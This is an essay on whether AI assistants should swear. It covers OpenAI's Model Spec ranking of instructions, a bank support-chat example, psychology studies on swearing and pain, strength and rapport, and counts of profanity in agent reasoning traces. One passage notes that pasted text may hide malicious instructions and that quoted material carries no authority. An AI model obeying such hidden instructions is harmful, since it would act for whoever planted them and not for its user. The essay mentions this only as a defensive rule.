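A clean default protects people who haven't said whether they want swearing. Those who would enjoy it lose a little fun until they ask for it, which takes one sentence, whereas people who would hate it can't unread a swear word. It therefore makes sense for the people who want swearing to ask.

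Letting users lift the default respects the wishes of those who ask the assistant to swear, which an outright ban would not. Developers benefit too, because a company that makes a homework helper can forbid swearing and one that makes a tool for comedy writers can encourage it, without the model's maker having to guess what each product needs.

Defaults also make an assistant predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a default the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and argues that defaults let people anticipate what a model will do without writing instructions for everything. ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026 surprised people partly because they thought they knew how it talked.

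### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a detailed version of this position. The edition of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who sets it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
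| Developer | Developers, plus some defaults in the Spec | Developers can lift the defaults by saying so |
| User | Users, plus some defaults in the Spec | Users and developers can lift the defaults by saying so |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults in the Spec | Users and developers, by saying so or through context |

Avoiding profanity is a guideline, the lowest of the five. A user can lift it explicitly by writing "you can swear", or implicitly, when the tone, the subject or their history with the assistant makes swearing fit.

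OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level because it wants to avoid being paternalistic. Truthfulness sits one level up, where only a stated instruction can change it. In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI writes that defaults like truthfulness shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". For example, the assistant shouldn't agree that the moon landing was faked just because a user chats as though it was. It can, however, reply casually to a user who chats casually, because little is lost if it misjudges the tone. That seems right for tone in general, though swearing is probably the part of tone people are most likely to mind.

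Two instructions at the same level can also conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the February 2025 rules as putting explicit instructions ahead of implicit ones, and only then later ones ahead of earlier ones. If a user writes "please don't swear" and an hour later types "this fucking thing has crashed again", the request still holds, because it was explicit and the outburst was at most an implicit sign that swearing was welcome. If later messages always took priority, the outburst would override the request.

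Under OpenAI's rules, quoted material and the assistant's own earlier messages carry no authority. OpenAI's example for quoted material is malicious instructions hidden in pasted text, but the rule also suits swearing. If a user pastes in an email from their landlord that is full of swearing, the email doesn't give the assistant permission to swear. An assistant that has already sworn doesn't gain permission to do it again either. In principle, this addresses the worry that an assistant will take its own swearing as encouragement.

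### The pirate, the cats and "yooooooooo"

OpenAI's example of an implicit override is a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The user never mentions swearing, but a realistic pirate would swear, so the request lifts the guideline. If the rule against profanity were one level higher, the user would have to say explicitly that the pirate may swear, which would be silly.

In the second example, a user explicitly asks for rap lyrics about cats with "fuck" in every line. OpenAI's approved reply contains those lyrics, and its example of a bad reply is an apology with an offer to "keep it PG".

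The pirate is a character and the rap is a song, so even someone who wanted to ban swearing could accept both if the ban covered only what the assistant says as itself. We can therefore learn little from these examples about the assistant's own voice.

The third example is about the assistant's own voice, but it contains no swearing. When a user opens with "Hello.", OpenAI wants a polite offer of help and marks "Yo! What's up?" as unprofessional. When a user opens with "yooooooooo", OpenAI prefers the casual reply and marks the polite one as a mistake, so the user's tone alone is enough to lift the default of sounding professional.

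Directly after the "yooooooooo" example, OpenAI adds that models should use profanity only in "clearly appropriate contexts". So a casual greeting is enough to make the assistant casual, but not enough for it to reply "fuck yeah". An assistant can match much of a user's register without swearing. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writes "girlllllll GUESS WHAT" and then says she is going to be a lawyer. The approved reply begins "Yessss congrats!", which matches her excitement without a taboo word.

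In the same passage, OpenAI asks for default replies polite enough "that a user could show them to a coworker", or to a teacher or doctor. This is a good test for an assistant that doesn't know who it's talking to, since people share replies, sometimes by accident. But coworkers differ, and a trainee at a law firm might hesitate to show a colleague a reply containing "damn" that a line cook could share freely. The test also covers only the default. The cat rap would fail it in many offices, but OpenAI still wants the model to write it, so the test doesn't help decide when to depart from the default.

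Even insults can be allowed if the user asks for them. OpenAI writes that the model should generally put a user's request for a roast ahead of its policy against abuse. Insults should require an explicit request like this, and a user who types "yooooooooo" has not asked to be called a useless prick.

### The rewrite of October 2026

OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec, so the 2025 wording shows its approach but may not be its current rule. The edition of 29 October 2026 dropped most of the detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), citing OpenAI's list of changes, reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. The new edition kept the ranking, and Mowshowitz says guidelines are still weak defaults that context can lift.

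The rewrite also added a default about following relevant social norms. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's idea of care now includes following professional norms. Giving more weight to preferences helps users who like swearing, but giving more weight to norms favours clean language wherever a human in the same job would use it. Together, the two changes could replace a specific rule about profanity, because a model that followed the norms people expect at a bank or a school wouldn't need to be told separately not to swear there.

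### A bank's support chat

Suppose a bank builds its support chat on one of OpenAI's models. The bank's instructions tell the model to help customers with cards, payments and accounts but don't mention tone. A customer writes, "hey, the petrol station wouldn't take my fucking card, what's going on?"

Under the October 2025 rules, the reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's fixed rules don't settle the matter, because avoiding profanity is only a guideline.
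2. The bank hasn't mentioned swearing, but the model has to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and to consider what the developer would plausibly want. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app whose developer mentions only recipes and cooking advice. When a user asks for sports news, the right reply steers back to food, although the developer never banned sport. In the same way, a bank that forgot to mention swearing almost certainly doesn't want any.
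3. The customer swore about the card and wasn't attacking anyone. That is a reason for the assistant to relax a little, but the customer hasn't asked it to swear.
4. A bank's support chat isn't a clearly appropriate context for profanity, so the default stands.

The assistant should write something like "That's a pain, let's find out why" and deal with the card, without remarking on the customer's language. OpenAI has a separate guideline against condescension, and it went badly when Virgin Money's chatbot told customers off for their vocabulary.

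Now suppose the customer adds, "you can swear too, I don't mind." This explicit user instruction overrides the guideline. But a developer outranks a user, and OpenAI counts the implied intent behind a developer's instructions as well as the words. The assistant probably still shouldn't swear, although that now depends on a guess about what the bank wants. Someone could object that the bank could have forbidden swearing but didn't.

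When a developer's instructions don't mention swearing, it is safe to assume that a bank doesn't want any, but a company that sells rude greetings cards might. A developer who cares can remove the doubt with one sentence in the instructions, though DPD's chatbot said it wasn't allowed to swear and then swore anyway.

Anthropic's rules for Claude also let users ask for crude language, so Anthropic takes roughly the same position. The customer swears in the first message but doesn't ask the assistant to use crude language, so that permission doesn't apply.

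### What "clearly appropriate" leaves open

If the customer types the same complaint into ChatGPT instead, there is no bank to consider, and ChatGPT has only the user's casual swearing and a rule about clearly appropriate contexts to go on. Some people would find "ugh, that's fucking annoying" a natural reply, while others would find it odd from a machine, especially about a declined card. The examples of the pirate, the cat rap and "yooooooooo" don't settle that disagreement.

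That is awkward for OpenAI, because it writes specific rules partly to reduce variation in how a model handles similar prompts. "Clearly appropriate" is enough to settle the cat rap, where hardly anyone needed guidance, but two sensible people could interpret the phrase differently for the declined card and train quite different assistants.

OpenAI also writes that its examples often use a hard prompt near an important boundary, but the cat rap is far from one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 rewrite have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases. The same criticism fits the older examples about profanity. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases to make it work. It would help a good deal to add an example of a user swearing about their own bad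 day, followed by the reply OpenAI wants, so that people would know what to expect.

Still, the vague wording has some merit, because more precise rules fail in obvious cases. "Swear only after the user has sworn" would keep the pirate character from swearing until the user did, and "swear whenever the user has sworn" would make the bank's assistant swear at customers. The word "clearly" is also useful because it means an assistant should not swear when it is unsure or when the case for swearing is only fairly good.

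### How long permission lasts

Permission to swear can also remain in place after the task it was given for is done. Suppose the user who wanted the cat rap then asks, in the same conversation, what to feed a kitten. Under OpenAI's general rule, a later message can replace an earlier one by changing the context. When it isn't obvious whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering factors such as how much time has passed.

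That works well for most instructions. Someone who mentioned being vegetarian an hour ago is still vegetarian. It works less well for swearing, because the user asked for "fuck" in some lyrics, not in advice on feeding the cat. The user can ask for the swearing back if the assistant wrongly drops it, but if the assistant wrongly keeps it, the user may copy a paragraph into a message to the cat-sitter before noticing. So permission to swear should probably cover only the task it came with, unless the user has made it general.

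An assistant can also lose track of instructions in a long conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT would shorten a conversation that had grown too long for the model to process, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user might not know which parts the model could still see. An instruction about swearing could be among the parts removed. This does little harm with a clean default, because an assistant that loses its permission to swear just goes back to being polite. It is worse when an assistant that swears on its own judgement loses someone's request to stop.

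### Hints and permission

If context alone can lift the default, the assistant has to judge when it does. A model that treats every casual sentence as permission to swear will behave just like one whose developer told it to swear at its own discretion. The third position can then become the second without anyone changing the rules.

OpenAI's recent direction makes this more likely. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Swearing in a casual chat is one of those situations if the only instruction is vague.

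The default still matters when there are no hints. The recipe from August had an expletive in the quantity of green onions. If the cook had been polite throughout, the expletive was clearly a mistake under a clean default. If the standard were the assistant's own judgement, someone could defend it as a matter of taste. OpenAI similarly says that published rules help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It says that it treats behaviour as a serious bug when training has accidentally taught a model to go against the Spec. It may then fix the model or change the Spec, but it has to make any change to the Spec in public.

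A passage in the October 2026 Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggests where to draw the line. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and adds that a prediction of what a user might eventually decide isn't a decision the user has already made. OpenAI had weightier choices in mind, such as whether to send an angry email, but the distinction works for swearing too. If a user has sworn or asked for a pirate, the assistant can reasonably treat that as a hint. But a guess that someone would enjoy a "fuck", based only on the kind of person they seem to be, isn't permission, even if the guess is correct.

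A stricter version of the position would stop the slide altogether. OpenAI could put profanity at the same level as truthfulness, so that only an explicit instruction would lift the default. To accommodate the pirate example, it could let hints decide how characters talk but require a request before the assistant swears as itself. This rule would be easy to explain and fairly easy to test. It would also have prevented most of the August swearing, including the swearing people liked.

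A clean default disadvantages users who would enjoy a sweary assistant but never think to ask for one, or feel foolish typing "you can swear" to a computer. A setting would help some of them. Notes that OpenAI published in January 2026 describe a personalisation menu where ChatGPT users can choose a tone and adjust things like warmth and emoji use, and a switch for swearing would fit there. Many people will never open the menu, and how much they lose depends on whether swearing does them any good.

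## Effects on the person who swears

Swearing seems to do people some good, at least in laboratories. Since 2009, psychologists have tested whether swearing helps people stand more pain, push harder and feel less hurt by rejection, and have mostly found that it does. These are effects on the speaker, so they don't automatically give an assistant a reason to swear.

### Hands in ice water

In the standard experiment, a volunteer keeps a hand in ice water for as long as they can bear while repeating a swear word at a steady pace. On another attempt, the same volunteer repeats a neutral word, such as one that describes a table, and the experimenter compares the two times. Ice water is useful because it hurts without doing damage. In *Swearing*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Stephens writes that the limit was five minutes and that he wanted volunteers to choose their own swear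 words.

Stephens, John Atkins and Andrew Kingston reported the first of these experiments in 2009, in a paper also called *Swearing as a response to pain*. When volunteers swore, they kept their hands in the water for longer, their hearts beat faster and they rated the pain as lower. But men who tended to catastrophise about pain (dwell on how awful it is) lasted no longer when they swore.

Stephens and Umland (2011) repeated the experiment with 71 undergraduates. The men averaged 130 seconds when swearing and 83 when not, and the women averaged 79 and 55. *F@#$ pain!* (Hay, Sills and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, reports that 73% of the volunteers lasted longer when they swore. However, only 22 of the volunteers were men, and their times varied enormously.

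Volunteers who said they swore a lot in daily life gained less from swearing in the experiment. Hay and colleagues take this to mean that frequent swearing weakens the effect. That may be right, but the experiment only compared people who already swore a lot with people who didn't, and the two groups could differ in other ways.

In 2020 Stephens and Robertson tested 92 people and registered their main predictions in advance. Volunteers kept a hand in ice water for an average of 74 seconds while saying "fuck" and 56 while saying a neutral word, a 33% increase. They also took 32% longer to report pain. The invented words "fouch" and "twizpipe" didn't relieve pain, and volunteers lasted 58 and 52 seconds while saying them. A panel that included a lexicographer chose these words from 60 supplied by an agency working for the painkiller brand Nurofen. The researchers didn't ask the volunteers whether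 saying "fouch" felt like swearing.

Swearing barely changed how strong people said the pain had been. Stephens and Robertson suggest that people report pain and pull their hands out at about the same level of discomfort each time, and that they take longer to reach that level when they swear.

The benefit has looked smaller in later studies. Hay and colleagues describe the effect on pain tolerance as large in 2009 and 2011, and as small to medium in 2020. The effect was medium in a 2017 comparison of English speakers, who said "fuck" or "cup", with Japanese speakers, who said "kuso" (shit) or "kappu" (cup). Effects often shrink when researchers repeat an experiment more strictly, but an extra 18 seconds in ice water is still a fair amount.

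### Strength

Swearing also seems to help with short bursts of effort. *Swearing as a performance aid* (Washmuth, Jiannine and Ballmann, 2026) reviews the experiments, which began in 2018. In one, 29 people produced 4.5% more power in a short, all-out cycling test when they repeated a swear word instead of a neutral one. In another, 52 people gripped 8% harder when they swore. The effect sizes, which divide the average gain by how much the gain varied from person to person, were 0.62 and 0.72. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

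The best-known study of swearing and strength appeared in *American Psychologist* in late 2025. Stephens and three colleagues had volunteers do a chair push-up, which means lifting your whole body off the seat with your hands and staying up for as long as possible. The volunteers repeated a word every two seconds while they held the position, according to ScienceBlog's *Swearing Unlocks Physical Strength You Already Have*. Particle.news' *Swearing Modestly Boosts Short-Burst Strength, American Psychologist Study Finds* reports that swearing extended the hold by about 11% across two experiments with 192 adults. Loh Down on Science's *Strength in Swears* puts the gain at about three seconds.

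Other tasks gave mixed results. Washmuth and colleagues describe an experiment in which 11 trained men moved the bar faster when they shouted a swear word before bench-pressing, but didn't do more repetitions. On a treadmill that got steadily faster and steeper, swearing improved people's mood but didn't help them run for longer.

Washmuth and colleagues conclude that it is too early to recommend swearing to athletes, because nobody has tested it outside controlled experiments. Their caution is worth taking seriously because they ran several of those experiments themselves.

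### Social pain

Few people chat with an assistant while holding a plank, but many complain to one after being left out or dumped. Philipp and Lombardo's 2017 experiment, which Hay and colleagues describe, is the most relevant here. It went like this:

1. Volunteers wrote about a time when they had felt included or a time when they had felt rejected.
2. They then repeated either a swear word or a neutral word aloud for two minutes.
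3. They rated their social pain, meaning the hurt of losing or nearly losing a connection with others, and put a hand in ice water.

Swearing eased the social pain of participants who had written about rejection and made them less sensitive to the ice water. Both effects were large. As with physical pain, people who swore less in daily life benefited more.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment, and repeating "fuck" for two minutes is quite different from telling someone that your ex is a fucking coward. A real complaint has a listener and a story, and either could matter more than the swearing.

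### Why it might work

The oldest explanation is that swearing causes arousal. A swear word carries an emotional charge, and saying one might set off the body's fight-or-flight response, which dulls pain. The faster heart rates measured in the 2009 and 2011 studies fit this explanation, but the 2018 strength tests found no sign of arousal and the 2020 study found no difference in heart rate. Stephens and Robertson suspect that four ice baths in a row had blunted the volunteers' reactions in the 2020 study. In 2022, Stapleton and colleagues still considered arousal the most feasible explanation for the pain relief.

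The evidence is mixed on whether swearing works by distracting people. Volunteers in the 2020 study found "fuck" more distracting than the neutral word, with average ratings of 60 and 42 out of 100, but their ratings of distraction, emotion and humour didn't predict how much longer they lasted. In the chair push-ups, distraction did seem to account for some of the gain. Distraction may help with effort but not with pain, or one of the results may be a fluke.

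Stephens now favours disinhibition, the idea that breaking a small rule loosens people's restraint in general. Keele University's *Swearing frees the mind to “go for it”, Keele study finds* presents the 2025 paper as the strongest evidence yet for this. Volunteers who swore reported more confidence and "flow", the feeling of being absorbed in a task. But Washmuth and colleagues point out that this route explained only 14% of the variation in the effect, so much of it may have other causes.

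*The effect of swearing on error-related negativity* tested disinhibition more directly, using a brain signal that follows mistakes as an indicator. Swearing again strengthened people's grip but didn't change the signal. The researchers thought the effect of swearing had probably worn off before the end of the long brain test. Even so, they concluded that disinhibition may be of limited use in explaining the gains in strength.

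If swearing works because it breaks a taboo, a rude gesture should work as well as a rude word. Hay and colleagues describe a study in which repeatedly raising a middle finger helped people tolerate ice water about as much as saying "fuck" did. Two other experiments, in which volunteers held the finger up without moving it, found no benefit.

### People know when they are swearing

In a drug trial, patients don't know whether they have taken the drug or a sugar pill. Researchers can't blind volunteers in this way in a swearing study, because people know when they are saying "fuck" every three seconds. Volunteers who expect swearing to help may try harder. Many probably did expect it to help, since a Netflix series and an episode of *MythBusters* had both covered the idea. PsyPost's *Swearing helps people perform better when peak performance is needed, study finds* raises the same problem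 with the 2025 paper, and Stephens and Robertson admit they can't rule it out in theirs.

The invented words don't solve this, because participants may have heard on television that swearing reduces pain, but they wouldn't have heard that about "twizpipe". The Japanese results help a little more. Stapleton and colleagues note that Japanese speakers have no custom of swearing when they are hurt, so they hadn't learned to associate the two. The participants could still have guessed what the experiment was about.

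The comparison with a neutral word is also weak because, as Washmuth and colleagues note, the strength studies had no condition in which people stayed silent. Repeating "wooden" may distract people, and swearing may simply distract them less.

Several teams have replicated the gains in pain tolerance and strength, but Washmuth and colleagues describe the strength researchers as a small network that relies mostly on students. Hay and colleagues call the pain relief reliable across six studies, though Stephens co-authored both that review and four of the studies. The basic effect is probably real, since studies keep finding it. No one yet knows how much of it comes from the swearing and how much from expectation.

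### Who gets the benefit

In all these experiments, the benefit went to the person who swore. Suppose a user types "this piece of shit won't compile". If the swearing relieves them a little, an assistant that asks them to mind their language takes away that relief for no good reason. So the research supports letting users swear without scolding them.

This evidence is fairly weak support, because the volunteers swore aloud and most users type. The closest evidence comes from people who swore in their heads. According to Washmuth and colleagues, this didn't strengthen their grip but did help them hold a plank and a wall sit for longer.

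The research gives much less support to an assistant that swears. A user whose assistant writes "that's a shit situation" hasn't sworn, so there is no reason to expect the same relief. Hay and colleagues note that nobody has tested what happens to someone's pain when another person tells them to "ignore that fucking pain".

In another experiment that Washmuth and colleagues report, people did an all-out exercise test of power while someone encouraged them, with or without swearing. The swearing made no significant difference overall, but the men produced less power when they heard it. In a separate experiment, however, people bench-pressed worse to music with censored lyrics than to the explicit version. Censoring a song changes more than its rudeness, though, and neither experiment tested swearing by a machine.

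A defender of assistants that swear could argue that they help indirectly, because a user who was holding back might then feel free to swear too and get the relief. That could happen, but an assistant that lets users swear without comment offers much of the same freedom, and users can swear aloud whatever the assistant's own rules are.

### Swearing in reasoning text

Some language models swear when they get stuck on hard tasks. In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI published two studies of this by Connor Frank. Frank studied agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, and searched the reasoning text and messages from each run (one attempt at one task) for swearing.

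Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) looked at a single model, made by the company Thinking Machines. The model wrote "fuck" 316 times across 50 of 2,655 runs, but 241 of those came from two runs in which it got stuck in a loop. In one of the two, a reply about as long as a novel repeated the same few sentences. The count excludes censored spellings, such as the "F\*CK" that the model wrote 787 times in another run while failing to match the colour of a pixel.

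Much of this swearing would sound familiar to a programmer. When the model found that its own cleanup command had been stopping its jobs, it wrote "FUCK" and then "I KILLED IT MYSELF!!!" It also swore when it made progress, writing "HOLY SHIT. FINALLY I UNDERSTAND THE TASK".

Five days later, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026) extended the search to 200,353 runs by 102 models. Only 14 models wrote any swear word, counting "wtf", and six wrote "fuck". Charter 97's *ИИ начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026) ("AI has started swearing when solving difficult problems") reports that 635 runs, or about 0.3%, contained swearing. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs, and nearly always with "wtf".

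All 14 models came out on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models never swore in 60,949 runs, but 23 of them provided too little reasoning text for us to learn much from it. A better comparison is between two versions of MiMo on the same set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 4. The April version swore in none of its 198 runs, and V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198.

Nobody knows why models started swearing more. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports Frank's working theory that companies now train models on harder tasks, so the models reach more dead ends, where people's frustrated language from the training text may resurface. Older models could swear too, and TechSpot cites a December 2025 bug report in which Claude wrote "fuck this" when facing a broken coding challenge.

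These studies don't explain why ChatGPT swore at recipes in August. None of the 14 models is OpenAI's, and almost all the swearing was in reasoning text.

### What the failure rates cover

TechSpot's 12% success rate for runs with profanity, which it compares with 39% "across all runs", comes from the 33 graded runs in which models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck". Of those, 29 failed and four succeeded. The figure leaves out most of the 635 swearing runs, including all those where the strongest word was "wtf".

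| Result | Runs it covers |
|---|---|
| 46 of 48 failed | Graded runs in which Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" |
| About 75% failed | All graded runs by Inkling 2 Small |
| 29 of 33 failed (12% succeeded) | Graded runs in which any other model wrote "fuck" |
| 39% succeeded | "All runs", in TechSpot's words |

The 39% is harder to interpret. It can't be the rate for Inkling 2 Small, which succeeded only about a quarter of the time. If it covers all 102 models and every kind of task, it includes many easy runs and many models that never swear. A fair comparison would be between runs with and without swearing by the same model on the same task.

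Even a fair comparison wouldn't show that swearing causes failure, because hard tasks could cause both. None of Inkling 2 Small's runs under 100 steps contained "fuck", while 29 of the 370 runs of 500 steps or more did. A run usually gets that long because the task is big or things keep going wrong. Vals AI warns that the longest runs also came from particular sets of tasks, so length alone may not explain the swearing.

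MiMo V2.6 Pro is a partial exception, because it tended to write "fuck" in the first half of a run. But it usually did so just after a check had failed, so the trouble still came before the swearing. The two runaway loops are the most likely cases of swearing doing harm, because the repeated text filled the space the model had to work in. Repeating a phrase with no swearing in it, such as "the result is the result", would have caused the same problem.

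TechSpot says there is no sign that models benefit from swearing as people do. The figures can't show whether models benefit, because we don't know how the same runs would have gone without swearing. To find out, someone would have to give a model the same tasks many times and suppress the swearing in half of the attempts.

Swearing isn't a very useful warning sign for developers either. If Inkling 2 Small writes "fuck", the run will probably fail, but most of its runs fail anyway, and 96% of the failed runs didn't contain the word.

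### Whether the model is frustrated

"I'm LOSING MY MIND", which MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote while trying to copy another program's behaviour, may or may not be a sign of distress. In the data, the swearing tends to follow failed checks and discoveries, which is when people swear too. We would expect this pattern if the model felt something like frustration, but also if it had learned from millions of programmers' complaints which words usually come after a failed test. Wilton finds the resemblance uncanny, but we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

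Experiments that deliberately frustrate a model have the same limitation. In *Gemma Gets Help*, researchers told Google's Gemma model over 20 turns, in neutral language, that its answers were wrong, and its replies scored steadily higher for frustration. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found similar behaviour in several Gemma and Gemini models, and had reduced it with a form of preference training. But training a model to write calmer text might remove a feeling, hide one, or change only the words.

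## Swearing and rapport

Swearing may also bring people closer, which can benefit the listener as well as the speaker. An assistant's "fuck" might make the user feel that the assistant is on their side. There is decent evidence that people who swear together often get on well, but much less that a machine can build rapport in the same way.

### Why breaking a rule can build trust

Swearing signals trust only because it is slightly risky. A new colleague who waits for the manager to leave the room and then tells you that the meeting was "a load of shit" is relying on you not to repeat it. Calling the meeting tedious would have been safer, and so would have shown less trust in you.

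The signal should be stronger from people who risk more by swearing. This fits a report by Stapleton and colleagues that swearing is especially likely to signal intimacy among women, who generally face more disapproval for it.

Swearing can also show that someone belongs. In a group where everybody swears, joining in is a way to show solidarity, particularly when the group is having a hard time. Because people avoid swearing in formal settings, a swear word can also signal that a conversation is relaxed.

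### Swearing at work

The classic field study, *Expletives as solidarity signals in FTAs on the factory floor* (Daly, Holmes and colleagues, 2004), drew on 35 hours of recorded talk from one team at a New Zealand soap factory and analysed a few exchanges closely. FTAs are face-threatening acts, such as complaints and refusals, which can embarrass or annoy the hearer. People usually soften them with polite language, but these workers made their complaints stronger by swearing.

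*Expletives*, the Language in the Workplace project's summary of its own research, quotes members of one team swearing as they complained to each other. Russell told Lesia, who planned the shifts, that he was "fucking sick of this line". Ginette, the team's coordinator, moaned to a packer called Sue about a colleague with no computer skills, and ended with "I'm fucked off". The researchers concluded that swearing worked as a form of politeness inside the team, whose members complained and refused things quite differently with outsiders.

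The recordings are good evidence because they show what people said at work without relying on memory. But the researchers chose which exchanges to analyse and studied only one team. The recordings also can't show whether swearing made the team closer or whether a close team felt free to swear, though both are probably true to some extent.

Research on other workplaces has relied more on what people say about their own swearing. In 2007 Baruch and Jenkins described swearing at work as a sign of solidarity and a way to release stress. *Swearing at Work*, which Baruch published with other colleagues in 2017, reports interviews with 52 professionals in Britain, France and the United States, nearly all of them lawyers, doctors or business executives. Almost everyone admitted to swearing. One British executive thought that swearing with colleagues "proves an easiness that we have with one another",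 and others connected it with trust and belonging.

Interviews like these show what people believe swearing does for them, and its actual effects may be less favorable. Some of the swearing also had little to do with affection. Several doctors considered swearing bad practice but did it to fit in, and a Frenchwoman who worked in engineering swore so that the men would respect her.

The interviewees mostly swore face to face, with close colleagues. They kept it out of emails, letters, phone calls and formal meetings, and most avoided it with clients. An assistant that swears at work would often do so in writing and to a customer, the situations in which the interviewees were most careful. Still, chatting with an assistant is less formal than writing a letter to a client, and plenty of people swear in text messages.

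### Friends and acquaintances

Twitter users swear more with acquaintances than with friends, whereas we would expect them to swear most with their closest friends if swearing is a sign of trust. The University of Eastern Finland's *People swear on social media more with acquaintances than with friends* describes the 2025 study behind this finding, led by the linguist Mikko Laitinen. Laitinen's team searched posts from 2006 to 2023 for more than 2,300 spellings of "fuck". According to Monash Lens, the data covered 5,660 networks, more than 435,000 users and 7.8 billion words.

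People used "fuck" more in loosely connected networks, where most members were acquaintances, than in tightly connected ones. They rarely used it in networks of fewer than 15 people, however close those people were. In networks of around 100 to 120 people, friends and acquaintances used it about equally often.

This is a problem for the simple version of the trust theory, but perhaps not a serious one. Most Twitter posts are public, so someone who swears there is performing for an audience as well as talking to a friend, and close friends may swear in private messages instead. A count of "fuck" also mixes friendly swearing with abuse. Still, the study shows that swearing in front of someone is weak evidence of being close to them, at least online.

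### Matching, and matching too much

Accommodation theory explains why swearing can spread through a conversation. People speak more like the other person when they want to seem closer, and less like them when they want to mark a difference. A lawyer in *Swearing at Work* called swearing "contagious", and an executive said he matched his language to that of whoever he was with.

People don't copy everything, though. If a teenager tells the head teacher that the exam was "well shit, innit", and the head teacher replies "yeah, well shit, innit", the reply sounds like mockery or a desperate attempt to be liked. Accommodation works best when it is partial and uses words the speaker might plausibly use anyway.

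Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested something close to this with language models. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use Queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They got suggestions in standard American English for one video and in their own way of speaking for the other. They could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

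Both groups relied more on the suggestions in standard English. The speakers of African American English also trusted the standard version more, found it less frustrating and preferred it overall. The users of Queer slang had no clear preference, but they felt more "social presence", or sense of company, from the model that used their slang.

An assistant that swears is less likely to seem to be appropriating someone's identity than one that adopts a dialect, because swearing doesn't belong to any one community. But it can still seem to be pandering. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that users felt more social presence from a chatbot that complimented them than from a neutral one. When the chatbot changed its opinions to suit the user, how authentic it seemed depended on whether it was also complimentary. People seem to judge a chatbot's friendliness as a whole, so the same "fuck yeah"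 might be fine from an assistant that sometimes disagrees with them but grating from one that already praises everything they write.

### A speaker with nothing to lose

The trust explanation mostly fails for an AI assistant. The assistant risks nothing by swearing, so any trust it seems to show is false intimacy. Its developer can suffer if a user posts a screenshot, but few users would take that risk as a sign that the assistant trusts them.

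Belonging to a group is also difficult for an assistant. Russell was stuck working on the line, so he could tell Lesia he was sick of it. An assistant has never packed soap, and it will be just as friendly to Russell's manager an hour later.

The case for an AI assistant swearing is stronger when swearing only signals that a conversation is relaxed. If an assistant writes "yeah, that error message is bullshit", a programmer learns that they don't need to phrase their next question formally. That is true and useful whether or not the assistant trusts anyone. But a casual sentence without swearing could do much the same.

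Swearing by a machine might work better than this argument suggests, for two reasons. First, people often apply social habits to machines that behave a little like humans, even when they know they are talking to a machine, so they may warm to a swearing assistant without considering what it has risked. Second, swearing can create a feeling of closeness between strangers. Stapleton and colleagues cite research on the Swedish YouTuber PewDiePie, whose swearing helped to build a relaxed relationship with viewers he had never met. His case differs from an assistant's because he was a person and could lose those viewers, but he clearly wasn't trusting each of them individually.

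### The robot that swore at its own mistakes

The best direct test of swearing by a machine comes from Shippy and colleagues, who used a Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera. For the online studies, they filmed it bumping a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen, then edited the sound to make a silent, a clean and a cursing version of each video. The clean remarks were "Oh no!", "Oops" and "Ah drat!", and the curses were "Goddammit!", "Shit" and "Oh fuck!"

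Each participant watched all nine videos, each about nine seconds long. After each video they rated the robot's warmth, competence, humour, likeability and resemblance to a human, and how uncomfortable it made them. They also showed how close they felt to the robot by choosing from pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

Both the students and the members of the American public rated the robot as warmer, more competent, funnier and more human-like when it acknowledged its mistake than when it stayed silent, and they felt closer to it. The comparison between the curse and the clean remark is more mixed:

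| Rating | Students | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, competence, human-likeness | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Closeness | Higher for the curse | No significant difference |
| Humour | Higher for the curse | No significant difference |
| Discomfort | Higher for the curse | Higher for the curse |
| Likeability | Higher for the clean remark | Higher for the clean remark |

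The general public found the robot that cursed no more likeable than the one that kept quiet, so cursing cancelled the likeability the robot gained by acknowledging the mistake.

Some participants disliked "Goddammit!", the curse in the videos of the bumped table, because of its religious meaning. When the researchers removed those videos, the students no longer found swearing more uncomfortable or less likeable than clean remarks. The general public's results did not change, so the choice of word can't fully explain the negative reactions.

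The third study took place in a campus library, where the robot handed out gift bags. It bumped into a table in front of each participant, then either said nothing or said "oops" or "dammit". Participants rated how friendly and funny the robot was, its service and the overall experience. The researchers also watched recordings for reactions such as laughter.

Only the ratings for funniness differed significantly. "Oops" and "dammit" both averaged 4.3 out of 5, and silence averaged 3.2. About three-quarters of the people who heard "dammit" laughed, as did 71% of those who heard "oops" and 17% of those who heard nothing. After "dammit", 88% of people called the robot relatable, compared with 65% after "oops" and 17% after silence, but the difference between the two words wasn't statistically significant.

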